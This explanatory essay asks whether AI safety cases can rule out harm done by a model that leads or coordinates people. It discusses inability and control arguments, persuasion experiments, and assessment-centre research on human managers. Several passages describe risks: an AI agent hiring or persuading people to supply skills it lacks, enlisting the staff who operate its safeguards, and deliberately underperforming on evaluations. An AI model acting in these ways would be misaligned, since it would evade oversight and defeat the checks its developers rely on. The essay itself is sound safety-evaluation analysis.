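# Measuring leadership and coordination ability in AI systems

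## Why a safety argument needs leadership measured

Leadership ability is the ability to make a group achieve more of a goal than it would with an average leader or none. Employers have tested managers for it for about a century, but interest in testing AI systems for it is recent and comes partly from AI safety. Developers of highly capable systems sometimes argue that a system is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe, citing tests of what the system can do by itself. But people who lack a skill often get a job done by directing others who have it. If an AI system can do the same, tests of the system alone cover only part of what it could bring about.

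### Safety cases and inability arguments

In nuclear power, aviation and several other hazardous industries, a company that wants to build or operate something dangerous writes a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The practice developed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics began to doubt that following design rules made a plant safe. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to explain why its safety measures keep the risk acceptable rather than just record them in a checklist. In one of the paper's examples for an AI system, the developer must show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per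 year. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a safety case more briefly as a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument linking the two.

Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the idea of safety cases has reached the safety policies of leading AI developers and several international research agendas. AI companies do not yet write safety cases to the standard of a nuclear operator. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that the rigour of aviation would be hard to match.

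One common argument in a safety case is the inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares the AI system to a robber and the catastrophe to the theft of a diamond. Someone might think the diamond is safe because the robber is in jail, or because this robber does not steal. The inability argument is that the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. The argument has to hold in every realistic setting, including one where nobody monitors the system and it has plenty of computing power.

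Nobody can test such a claim directly, because the test would itself cause the catastrophe. Testers therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the harmful plan they stand for. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this procedure to cyberattacks. They begin with a risk model, which names an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In their example, a technical novice uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. From the risk model they derive proxy tasks, in this case "capture the flag" exercises that test the same hacking skills in a practice environment. Then they measure whether the system lets the novice perform these tasks as well as an attacker from a higher tier of skill. If it does not, the developer infers that the system could not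 make the novice that dangerous in reality either. The inference also needs other premises, for instance that the testers are about as inventive as the people who might misuse the system.

### The route through other people

Suppose that a harmful project requires five technical skills. A developer tests an AI system on a proxy task for each skill, the system fails all five, and the developer concludes that it cannot carry out the project. This conclusion does not follow if the system can recruit five people who would each pass one of the tasks, divide the work among them and keep them working until they finish. The test results are still correct, but the system does not need to have the skills itself. To repair the argument, the developer must add the premise that the system cannot get the missing skills from people or other AI agents either.

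The framework of Clymer and colleagues could include that premise, because testers start by listing strategies for causing harm, and "lead a group of specialists" could be on the list. But their sample tasks require much less than leading a group. One tests whether AI systems can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the template of Goemans and colleagues, a human attacker decides what to do and the AI system contributes skill. An AI leader would reverse these roles, so an experiment that measures how much a model helps a novice would probably miss the model's ability to lead.

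Disputes over which abilities a harm requires have already arisen. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers judged that DeepMind had not established the claim about stealth. They pointed to faulty software updates that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more with no stealth involved. Delegation challenges the same step in the argument, from "this harm needs ability X" to "a system without X is safe".

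An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal with limited supervision, can already technically hire people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) writes that an agent with a payment card and a login to a freelance marketplace gains the physical abilities of the people it hires, who may not know the larger plan. He describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents post jobs for humans. One job was to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Some users have called the platform a scam, and Krook's paper is a legal analysis that does not measure what agents can get done by hiring people. The five-skill project is much harder than arranging a Pepsi delivery because it requires a system to persuade individuals, organize them into a working group, and hold the group to its plan.

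Persuading one person once is the best-measured of these. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. AI systems shifted people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. In a further experiment, each participant could donate some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. This evidence is strong, but it covers only text conversations between strangers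 and requests that cost at most £1.

Being good at changing someone's mind doesn't imply being able to organize several people, because their work is connected. In the donation experiment, each person's donation counted separately and nobody had to wait for anyone else. In a project, one person's output is another's input, so a capable specialist who gets the wrong assignment, or the right one a week late, can stall everyone. According to *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), an AI manager would have to turn a vague goal into tasks with clear dependencies, assign them, monitor progress, revise the plan and keep the people it answers to informed.

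Holding people to a plan requires influence that lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give after about four and a half months. The follow-up shows that success in a single conversation can't substitute for measuring commitment. It doesn't prove that an AI system could not keep a group together, because the participants had only one conversation, whereas a leader would keep talking to followers, settling quarrels and paying wages.

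To rule out a system causing harm through people, a developer only needs to show that it reliably fails at one of three steps: persuasion, organizing, or commitment. Failure at persuasion now looks hard to show, at least in text, and a system with money can often pay people instead of persuading them. The developer therefore has to test organizing or commitment, and persuasion experiments provide almost no information about either.

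Leadership would still matter if safety cases stopped using inability arguments, which some safety researchers would say are on their way out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that relies mainly on control, meaning safeguards that would stop a capable system from doing damage, and says there is a strong case for dropping the inability branch altogether. As Clymer and colleagues describe it, a control argument is that the system and its users cannot get around the safeguards. A system that can enlist the people who run those safeguards has one more way around them.

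### What a test has to get right

The language for judging tests comes largely from psychology. It is easiest to explain with a supermarket chain that is choosing store managers.

A construct is the unobservable ability that a test is meant to measure. The chain sees only how a candidate behaves in an interview or on the shop floor, and must infer her leadership ability from that. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating the score as a measure of the construct. If the candidates who do best in the interview later run stores no better than the others, the interview has little validity as a test of leadership, even if everyone found it impressive.

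The main difficulty with proxy tasks is validity. Goemans and colleagues' template requires the developer to defend, as a separate claim, that the tasks and test conditions represent the real ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that scores on proxy tasks do not always predict real outcomes, especially where people and AI systems interact. It proposes that before researchers apply a finding to unfamiliar tasks, the proxy should explain enough of the variation in results, for example more than a quarter, on similar tasks that were not used to build the prediction.

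Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. In the simplest model, each observed score is a true score plus a random error unrelated to it, so that

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between candidates. If true differences have a variance of 6 and errors a variance of 2, reliability is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Two interviewers who watch the same candidate on the same morning and score her 4 and 9 out of 10 have a reliability problem. Getting them to agree does not guarantee validity, because they could both be scoring her charm instead of her leadership.

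Ground truth is an independently known correct answer or outcome that a tester can score a response against. A manager's estimate of the stock in the back room has a ground truth because someone can count the boxes, but nobody can look up whether her decision to reorganize the night shift was correct.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under the same conditions. To say that a candidate handled a simulated staffing crisis well, the chain needs to know how its current managers handled the same crisis with the same information and an hour to respond. The choice of group can change the conclusion. In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems led randomly recruited members of the public by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6.

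Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. It includes careful prompting, suitable tools, and fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task done well. Clymer and colleagues stress elicitation because success at a task proves that a system has an ability, while failure may only mean that the elicitation was inadequate or that the system underperformed on purpose. Similarly, a human candidate who does not know that she may change the staff rota will look like a weaker manager than she is.

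### Why leadership is harder to test than coding

Tests of leadership have no ground truth to score against, and testers can't repeat them under identical conditions. A coding test comes close to the ideal because the tester can run the model's program and see whether it passes. In capture-the-flag exercises, the ground truth is a hidden piece of text, and the tester can repeat the exercise a hundred times without changing the conditions.

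The results of leadership depend on other people. Two teams may get the same instructions, and one may finish while the other fails because of their skill, their mood or how long they have known each other. A manager quoted in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an account of workplaces where AI systems direct staff, complained of workers who decide "I'm gonna ignore it and do my own thing", which disrupts everyone else's work. That could reflect the system's poor leadership or something about those workers. The employer's backing also makes the result harder to interpret. Going against the AI system's output had consequences in these workplaces, and the same system might get far less obedience with no employer behind it. Testers can average out some of the differences between people by using many groups, but that is expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues needed thousands of participants to measure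 persuasion, where each conversation yields a result, and a leadership test may need a whole team for every data point.

Plans also can't be graded against an answer key. Two experienced managers facing the same crisis may write different plans that are both sound. Only one gets carried out, so nobody learns what the other would have achieved. A bad plan also sometimes succeeds through luck. Testers can ask experts to grade plans on paper, but the score then reflects the experts' opinion, and they may prefer a plan that reads well to one that would work.

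In a safety argument, the dangerous error is to underestimate a system's ability to lead. Uncooperative followers, a clumsy prompt or a grader that accepts only a narrow range of approaches can each make a capable leader look harmless, and a developer hoping to release the system has little reason to look for the error. It is unclear whether anyone can build a test of leadership and coordination good enough that a low score would justify concluding that an AI system could not get people or other AI agents to do what it cannot do itself.

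## What leadership and coordination ability mean

Before testers can measure leadership, they have to decide what counts as leading well, and organizational researchers disagree about that. Some define leadership by the qualities of the person who leads, some by the jobs a group needs done, and some by the difference a leader makes to the group's results. A good store manager often satisfies all three definitions, but a more unusual leader, such as a language model that directs people or other AI agents, can satisfy some and not others.

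### Traits, functions and effects

The oldest definition of a leader is a person with certain traits, such as intelligence or an outgoing personality. Researchers have looked for these traits for over a century, according to the review *Great man or great myth*, and the ones they have found predict leadership only weakly. In *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence among the people in such studies. Even at 0.27, intelligence accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in leadership. Personality traits have similar correlations with leadership, from 0.16 to 0.24. But DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) point out that these studies did not compare different kinds of trait with each other, so it was unclear whether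 the effects were independent. All these figures also come from studies of people, and they give testers little reason to use a language model's score on an intelligence test to predict how well it would lead.

The functional definition starts instead from what the group needs. In 1962 Joseph McGrath wrote that a leader's main job is to handle, or get someone else to handle, any need that the group is not meeting well. Hackman and Walton took up the idea in 1986. For example, a leader might find equipment for a group that has none, or settle the argument in a group that can't agree on its goal. *Team leadership* (Zaccaro, Rittman and Marks, 2001) uses a list of 13 such functions, which cover finding information, using it to solve problems, and managing people and materials. A later review, *Leadership in teams* (Morgeson, DeRue and Karam), lists 15.

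Under the functional definition, it does not matter who performs the functions. In *Rethinking Leadership, or Team Leaders Are Not Music Directors*, Hackman describes the Orpheus Chamber Orchestra, which plays without a conductor. During rehearsals, a member sometimes leaves the stage, listens from an audience seat and reports back on the balance between sections. Hackman thinks Orpheus has much more leadership than orchestras with famous conductors.

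This definition can become circular. If a leader's job is to do whatever the group needs, then every successful group had a good leader and every failed group had a bad one. Zaccaro and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that the task, the setting and the members determine which functions a group needs. A tester who relies on this reply has to write down what the group lacks before the group starts work.

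The causal definition looks only at results. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024), in *How Do You Find A Good Manager?*, define a good manager as someone who consistently causes a team to produce more than the sum of its parts. They assign managers to several teams at random and control for individual skills, so that

leader effect = average, over the leader's teams, of (actual result − result expected from individual skills).

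If a manager's three teams were expected to score 50, 55 and 60 points and they scored 58, 61 and 67, her effect is the average difference, (8 + 6 + 7) ÷ 3, or 7 points. Without random assignment, managers who seem better might just have better teams. Teams can also affect how their leaders behave. Hackman cites studies in which leaders became more democratic when their teams were competent and more directive when their teams were not, so a democratic style can accompany good results without causing them.

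The causal definition fits a safety argument best, because the danger lies in what the group gets done, however the leader brings it about. But a leader effect is a single number, so a tester can't use it to identify what a weak leader failed to do. The tester needs the functional definition for that.

### Coordination

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities, so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination.

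Suppose a flood closes a supermarket and its manager has two weeks to reopen it. Two crews need the only forklift, so they share a resource. The electricians' work is a prerequisite for installing the freezers. The new shelves must fit the suppliers' boxes to be usable. The cashiers and the person training them on the new tills have to be there on the same morning. All these activities serve one goal, which somebody has to break down into tasks.

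Malone and Crowston list several ways to manage each kind of dependency. The two crews could use the forklift in order of arrival, keep to fixed time slots, bid for it, or ask the manager to decide. Only the last requires a manager during the work. A group can therefore be well coordinated without anyone leading it, and a leader can improve coordination by choosing a good rule and letting the group follow it without further intervention.

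Their definition covers coordinating computer programs as well as people, but they note that a programmer usually controls a program's incentives completely, whereas people have complicated motives and emotions. Understanding these is usually an important part of coordinating people. An AI system could therefore be excellent at coordinating programs but poor at coordinating people.

### Four components of leadership

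To reopen the store, the manager has to set goals, assign roles, keep people committed and adapt the plan when something goes wrong. These four components are less detailed than the lists of 13 and 15 functions, but they are few enough to test separately. Testers need to check both the leader's behavior and its result, because a leader can do the right things without any effect.

| Component | Behavior to observe | Result that would reveal the ability |
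|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | The leader states what the group must achieve, by when, and how everyone will know it is done | Members who answer separately give the same account of the goal |
| Assigning roles | The leader finds out what each member can do before handing out tasks | The group gets more done than similar groups whose members get tasks at random |
| Keeping people committed | When someone misses a deadline, the leader finds out why and deals with the cause | Members who are free to quit finish the work they agreed to do |
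| Adapting plans | The leader changes the plan when new facts undermine it, and tells everyone affected | After a setback that the testers introduce, the group achieves more than similar groups that keep to the old plan |

Some writers would call only part of this leadership. *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (National Research Council, 2015) summarizes Kotter's view that leadership is setting direction, aligning people and motivating them, while management is planning, allocating resources and monitoring. A developer can ignore this distinction because a harmful project would need both leadership and management.

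A more serious gap is that the four components leave out getting money and equipment. Zaccaro and colleagues warn that a lack of material resources will cripple a team, no matter how motivated its members or how good its leader's solutions. An AI agent with a large budget could therefore get much more from a group than its score on the components suggests, so the developer has to assess the agent's access to resources separately.

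A test can also miss much of what leaders do if it gives them a finished team and a fixed task. Hackman reports a study by Ruth Wageman of teams that repaired equipment in the field, in which a team's design affected its performance almost 40 times as much as its leader's coaching did. Design here includes the team's members, size and task. Such a test therefore mainly measures coaching, which mattered less in Wageman's study.

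### Four hard cases

People easily mistake persuasion, planning, skill at the task, formal authority or popularity for leadership. The cases below separate most of these, and the three definitions give different results for each case.

| Case | Traits | Functions | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| An excellent plan that nobody follows | The planner may have every trait of a leader | She failed, because the group still lacked commitment | None, because the plan changed nothing |
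| A speaker who unites a group behind a bad plan | He probably has the traits of a leader | He supplied commitment but not a workable plan | Negative, if the group ends up further from its goal |
| A manager whose team would have done as well alone | He may have every trait of a leader | He did his job, if the group lacked nothing and he left it alone | None compared with no leader, but possibly positive compared with an average one |
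| A scheduler that allocates work perfectly to workers who cannot refuse | It has none of the personal traits that researchers studied | It led, if allocation was all that the group lacked | Positive, but only for workers of this kind |

The planner in the first case would get full marks on a test that grades written plans, so a planning test can't replace a leadership test. One ignored plan doesn't prove she can't lead. Zaccaro and colleagues note that an effective leader's team can still fail because of its members or a shortage of resources. If several groups ignore her, the cause is more likely to be her leadership.

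The speaker is persuasive and probably popular. High ratings from his followers would be poor evidence of leadership, because people readily credit leaders with what the team did. Hackman calls this the "leader attribution error". In one study he describes, when members of successful teams explained their success, over 60 percent of their first explanations concerned somebody's personality or behavior, often the leader's.

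Whether the speaker's effect is negative also depends on whose goal it is measured against. If he wanted only to fill a hall with cheering people, he succeeded. Testers must choose the goal in advance. For a safety argument, it should be the goal the AI system pursues, even if its followers want something else or don't know what they are working towards.

The planner and the speaker would each do badly on a causal test, but together they might lead a group well. An AI system that can inspire people but can't plan needs only one good planner among its followers. A system with a low overall score can therefore still have a dangerous strength, so testers should report the four components separately.

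The manager in the third case has formal authority and may get the credit for his team's work. Suppose his team would score 80 points with him or with no manager, and 70 with an average manager who interferes. He is 10 points better than the average manager but adds nothing to the team's score. An experiment that gives every team a leader can only compare leaders with each other. A developer also needs to know how much a group gains from having the AI system lead it at all, which requires testing some groups without a leader.

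Those groups have to go without one from the beginning. Hackman once watched the conductor Yuri Temirkanov start a Mahler symphony and then lower his hands to his sides while the orchestra played. Someone who saw only the concert might conclude that the orchestra didn't need him, but he had prepared it well in rehearsal.

Authority can also inflate a leader's effect. As in the workplaces described in *From Tool to Agent*, people may follow an AI system because their employer will punish them if they don't. Hackman counts anyone who helps create the conditions for good teamwork as exercising leadership, even without a formal role. To separate leadership from authority, testers could have the same AI system lead several groups, and give it the power to pay or dismiss people in only some of them. Both results matter for safety, because an AI system may have money to pay people.

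The scheduler has coordination ability and needs nothing else, because its workers can't refuse. Zaccaro and colleagues hold that a team whose actions are completely specified needs no leader, and that leadership begins where several solutions could work or where a solution is hard to carry out among people. On a strict reading of this view, the scheduler may not be leading. It does lead under the causal definition, but we can't infer from its success how it would manage workers who can argue or leave, because a leader's effect always depends on the kind of follower too. An AI system that directs obedient AI agents may be in nearly the same position as the scheduler, so a developer can't dismiss the risk from such a group just because the system fails to keep people committed.

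Skill at the task can also be mistaken for leadership. A manager who spends the two weeks rewiring the flooded store raises her team's output through her skill as an electrician rather than by leading. Weidmann and colleagues control for individual skills for this reason.

### Whether leadership is only intelligence plus persuasion

A skeptic could reply that leadership is just intelligence combined with the ability to persuade. On this reduction view, an intelligent person can work out how to choose a sensible goal, match people to tasks and repair a failing plan. Getting people to accept the goal, do the tasks and stay to the end is persuasion, repeated as often as necessary. The view also explains the first two hard cases, since the planner whom nobody follows lacks persuasion and the speaker with the bad plan lacks intelligence.

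The weak correlation between intelligence and leadership is little evidence against this view. If leading takes both intelligence and persuasiveness, a brilliant but unconvincing person will lead badly, so intelligence alone should predict leadership poorly. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) provides some evidence for the view. It found that the best predictors of how well people led included the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and the ability to read emotions in faces, which plausibly helps with persuasion.

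The view that leadership reduces to intelligence and persuasion could be false of human managers and still be roughly true of AI systems. Hackman would object that excellent team leaders also need emotional maturity and courage, which are forms of neither. But people need courage to confront a team because they can lose their colleagues' goodwill and their own peace of mind, and it is not obvious that a language model has anything to lose.

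If leadership ability in AI systems follows from reasoning and persuasion, developers could predict it from tests of those two abilities and would not need a separate test. Safety arguments would not be easier to make, because AI systems already out-persuade expert humans in text conversations. A developer would therefore have to assume that a sufficiently intelligent system can lead.

Researchers could test the view by measuring the intelligence and persuasiveness of many leaders and using both to predict their leader effects:

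predicted effect = a + b × intelligence + c × persuasion + d × (intelligence × persuasion).

The constants a, b, c and d are estimated from the data, and the last term allows for each ability helping more when combined with the other. If the reduction view is right, whatever the formula fails to predict is noise, and a leader whose groups do better than predicted is no more likely than anyone else to beat the prediction with new groups. If the same leaders keep beating it, they have some further ability. Two AI models with equal scores for reasoning and persuasion would be evidence against the view if one consistently got better results from its groups.

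Such a test could mislead in two ways. If the intelligence test is unreliable, some of the intelligence it misses will look like a separate skill at leading. And if defenders of the reduction view count everything that keeps a group together as persuasion, no result could prove them wrong. Researchers would therefore have to choose a persuasion test beforehand, preferably one in which each leader tries to influence people one at a time over several weeks. This would be fair to the reduction view, because the test would include lasting influence but leave out the dependencies between people's work.

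The evidence so far counts only against the simpler claim that leadership is intelligence alone. Weidmann and colleagues found that large differences between leaders remained after they controlled for problem-solving ability, typing speed and skill at the task, but they did not measure persuasion.

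## What assessment centers for human managers teach

Employers have tried for decades to score leadership by watching people do it. Their most elaborate method is the assessment center, a set of work simulations in which trained observers rate candidates, usually for management jobs. The overall rating predicts job performance moderately well, but the separate ratings for skills such as planning or influence are much more doubtful. That doubt matters for AI testing because scores for setting goals, assigning roles, keeping people committed and adapting plans would also be ratings of separate skills.

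### How an assessment center works

An assessment center is a procedure rather than a place. Jackson, Blair and Ingold (2024), in *Assessment centers*, describe it as a series of simulated work exercises, such as role-plays and group discussions, in which trained assessors rate what the participants do.

A supermarket chain that wanted to choose store managers this way would begin with a job analysis, asking experienced managers which tasks matter most and what good and bad managers do differently in them. From the answers it would list the qualities it wants to rate, called "dimensions". Meriac, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions*, mention counts of up to 168 labels for the dimensions employers have used. They adopt a scheme by Arthur and colleagues that sorts nearly all of them into seven: problem solving, organizing and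 planning, influencing others, awareness of others, communication, drive and stress tolerance.

The chain would then design exercises that resemble the job. In an in-basket exercise, the candidate gets the pile of messages waiting on a manager's desk and has limited time to decide how to handle each. In a leaderless group discussion, several candidates have to reach an agreement, such as how to divide a budget, with nobody in charge. In a role-play, the candidate talks to someone acting a part, perhaps a cashier who keeps arriving late.

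The assessors are often managers from the same organization. In *Trying to Understand the Different Pieces of the Construct Validity Puzzle*, Lievens (2002) taught his assessors to write down behavior instead of impressions, sort it by dimension, and only then rate it. For example, an assessor would write "asked the two quietest members for their opinion" rather than "seemed considerate." His training took two hours, but one US government center gave each assessor 32 hours of training.

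After each exercise, the assessors usually rate the candidate on every dimension it covers. If three exercises each cover the same five dimensions, the candidate gets 15 ratings. The score for a dimension such as planning is the average of its three ratings, and the overall rating is the average of all 15. At some centers, the assessors agree on the overall rating in a discussion instead.

The method began in the German armed forces in the late 1920s, according to *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024). In one test, an officer candidate had to instruct a group of soldiers in a mechanical task, such as making a coat hanger out of wire. During the Second World War, the US Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the forerunner of the CIA, used a similar procedure to choose spies and saboteurs. Over three days, candidates took intelligence tests, went through a mock interrogation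 and tried to build a small structure while stooges undermined and criticized them. Psychologists rated candidates on ten characteristics, including leadership, each in about six situations.

Companies took up the method after the war. The Michigan Bell Telephone Company introduced an assessment center in 1958, and AT&T soon used a revised version to select its own managers. AT&T also ran the Management Progress Study, which assessed young managers and followed them for years so that researchers could compare the ratings with how their careers turned out. In 1969, 12 organizations outside the military had assessment centers, but hundreds in North America did by the early 1970s.

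### How well the overall rating predicts performance

Researchers judge a selection method by its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and their job performance, usually as rated by their supervisors. A 1987 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Gaugler and colleagues put the coefficient for assessment centers at 0.37. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 0.29 in 2022, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, and raised it to 0.33 a year later. Much of this movement comes from statistical corrections rather than changes in assessment centers.

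One correction deals with the supervisors. Their ratings contain errors, which lower the correlation, so researchers estimate what it would be if they could measure performance perfectly:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the performance ratings).

In the 44 samples where Gaugler and colleagues could compare assessment ratings with job performance, the average observed correlation was 0.25. The performance ratings had a reliability of 0.61, and correcting for this raises the correlation to 0.25 ÷ √0.61, or 0.32.

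Another correction deals with range restriction. If the supermarket chain hires only candidates who score above 7 out of 10, it never learns how the rest would have done, and the correlation among the people it hired understates how useful the scores are for sorting all applicants. Gaugler and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.36 for this reason, but Sackett and colleagues rejected the adjustment. By Gaugler's own coding, 90 percent of the studies had no range restriction, and an adjustment that large would make sense only if everyone selected in the other 10 percent of studies had exactly the same score.

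The well-known figure of 0.37 also covers outcomes other than job performance, such as promotion and results in training. Sackett and colleagues used job performance alone and added two meta-analyses of more recent studies. In one, the observed correlation was 0.20, which rises to 0.26 after correction for errors in the supervisors' ratings. In the other, it was 0.17, which rises to 0.26 after the same correction and another for range restriction in the 12 studies that allowed it. The weighted average of all three meta-analyses is 0.29.

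*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raised the figure to 0.33. The team had previously assumed that supervisors' performance ratings had a reliability of 0.60, but newer evidence put it at 0.46 for managerial jobs, and lower reliability calls for a larger upward correction. Other researchers object that the team now corrects too little for range restriction, which can also matter in studies of current employees. The team replies that the effect is large only under unlikely conditions, for instance if the employer hired no more than a tenth of applicants on the basis of a very similar test.

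A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in performance. That is useful to an employer who has to choose somebody anyway, but many candidates who do badly in the exercises could still do well in the job. The correlation also varies between centers. Sackett and colleagues calculated that about a tenth of centers would fall below 0.17 when the average estimate was 0.29.

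Cheaper methods can predict job performance as well as assessment centers do, or better. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, have an average validity of 0.42, compared with 0.31 for general intelligence tests in older studies and 0.23 in studies from this century. Sackett and colleagues conclude that methods built around a particular job tend to predict performance in that job better than tests of general psychological traits. This is some reason to test AI systems on leadership tasks rather than infer their ability from reasoning scores, although the difference between assessment centers and intelligence tests was small in the older data.

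Assessment centers may indirectly measure intelligence and personality. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Collins and colleagues found that those traits together had a correlation of 0.84 with the overall rating, and they suggested that paper tests might replace the exercises. Meriac and colleagues disagree, concluding from 48 samples that dimension ratings explain a sizeable part of job performance that intelligence and personality do not. Earlier estimates of this added part range from 2 percent of the variation beyond intelligence to 18 percent beyond personality. Whether leadership reduces to a few general abilities is therefore as unsettled for human managers as it is for language models.

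### The exercise effect

In assessment centers, a candidate's scores on different skills within one exercise usually correlate more strongly than their scores on the same skill across exercises. If planning and influence were stable, separate skills, the opposite should happen. A candidate who plans well in the in-basket exercise should also plan well in the group discussion, and some candidates should score high on planning and low on influence within the same exercise. The correlations below are invented to illustrate the usual pattern.

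| Pair of ratings | Invented correlation |
|---|---|
| Planning and influence, both in the in-basket | 0.65 |
| Planning and influence, both in the group discussion | 0.60 |
| Planning in the in-basket and planning in the group discussion | 0.25 |
| Influence in the in-basket and influence in the group discussion | 0.30 |
| Planning in the in-basket and influence in the group discussion | 0.20 |

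A candidate's planning rating in the in-basket exercise predicts her influence rating in the same exercise well. But it predicts her planning rating in the discussion poorly, and hardly better than it predicts her influence rating there. The ratings seem to reflect how well she did in each exercise, whatever the assessors believed they were rating.

Sakoda questioned what the OSS ratings measured as early as 1952. In 1982, Sackett and Dreher found that ratings clustered by exercise and not by dimension, a pattern psychologists call the exercise effect. According to Dewberry, the effect has persisted even though researchers have tried giving assessors less to keep track of, training them in common standards, and having them agree on ratings after all the exercises.

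The assessors may be at fault if their general impression of a candidate influences every rating. But the ratings could also be accurate, because some people lead well in a group and badly in a one-to-one conversation, and assessors should rate them differently in each.

Lievens separated these explanations by controlling what the assessors saw. He showed 73 assessors (psychologists, managers and students) videotapes of four candidates for a sales manager's job. Each candidate's performance was either consistent or inconsistent across exercises, and either similar or different across dimensions. Only one candidate's ratings showed the pattern that designers of assessment centers hope for, and only when psychologists or managers did the rating. Lievens concluded that poor design and unreliable assessors both contribute to the exercise effect, but that the main cause may be that candidates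 really do perform differently in different exercises.

### The dispute over dimensions

In *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To*, Lance (2008) argued from 25 years of such findings that candidates' behavior is specific to the exercise and that assessors record it fairly accurately. He concluded that employers should stop scoring dimensions and instead score how well people perform tasks or roles.

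Almost all of the ten replies the journal printed defended dimensions. Arthur, Day and Woehr argued that many centers use badly defined dimensions and rate each with a single item, so weak results show only that the centers need repair. Howard described dimensions as groups of observable behaviors that matter for a job, and argued that employers need them to generalize from an exercise to a position. Moses blamed poorly run centers, as did Melchers and König. Connelly and colleagues pointed out that some candidates do well in every exercise, so something stable must affect their performance. Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011) report in *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers* that Lievens, among others, wanted more research on exercise scores before employers relied on them.

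Meriac and colleagues offered evidence for dimensions in the same year. They argued that a rating from one exercise, like a single exam question, shouldn't be expected to be reliable, and that researchers should instead study the pooled score for each dimension. Arthur and colleagues had already found that pooled scores correlate with job performance at 0.25 to 0.39, depending on the dimension.

Dewberry objects that a pooled planning score also reflects how good the candidate is at everything else in the center, so it could predict job performance even if nobody had measured planning at all. To settle the matter, researchers have to separate the score's components.

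Generalizability theory is a statistical method that divides the differences between candidates' scores into parts with different causes. Some candidates do better in everything, which is general performance. Some do better in the role-play than in the in-basket exercise, on every dimension. Some are better at planning than at influencing others, whatever the exercise, and this is the part a planning score is meant to measure. Others plan well in one exercise but not in another, which is an interaction between exercise and dimension. The rest is error. Dewberry compares four studies that used the method on real assessment centers, with over 4,000 candidates in total.

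| Share of the variation in pooled dimension scores | New Zealand, retail (2005) | US government (2013) | Southeast Asia, government (2016) | UK police (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General performance | 32% | 34% | 53% | 36% |
| Exercise | 34% | 23% | 25% | 36% |
| Exercise and dimension combined | not estimated | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| Dimension | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Error | 32% | 26% | 11% | 25% |

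Dimensions account for only 1 or 2 percent of the variation in every study. Dewberry concludes that it is now "beyond reasonable doubt" that assessment centers do not measure stable dimensions, and that employers should stop using them for this purpose. He also uses these studies to answer the 2008 replies. All four centers followed the recommended practice, and two of the studies used several items per dimension. The US center had dimensions close to the ones Arthur's team recommended, and its raters were consistent enough, with a single-rater reliability of 0.76.

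The interaction between exercise and dimension is harder to interpret. It could be real, in the way that an extravert is talkative at a party but quiet at a funeral. Dewberry suspects it is a side effect of rating only some dimensions in each exercise. If assessors rate planning in the in-basket but not in the role-play, a candidate who is good at in-baskets gets a higher planning score, whether or not she is good at planning.

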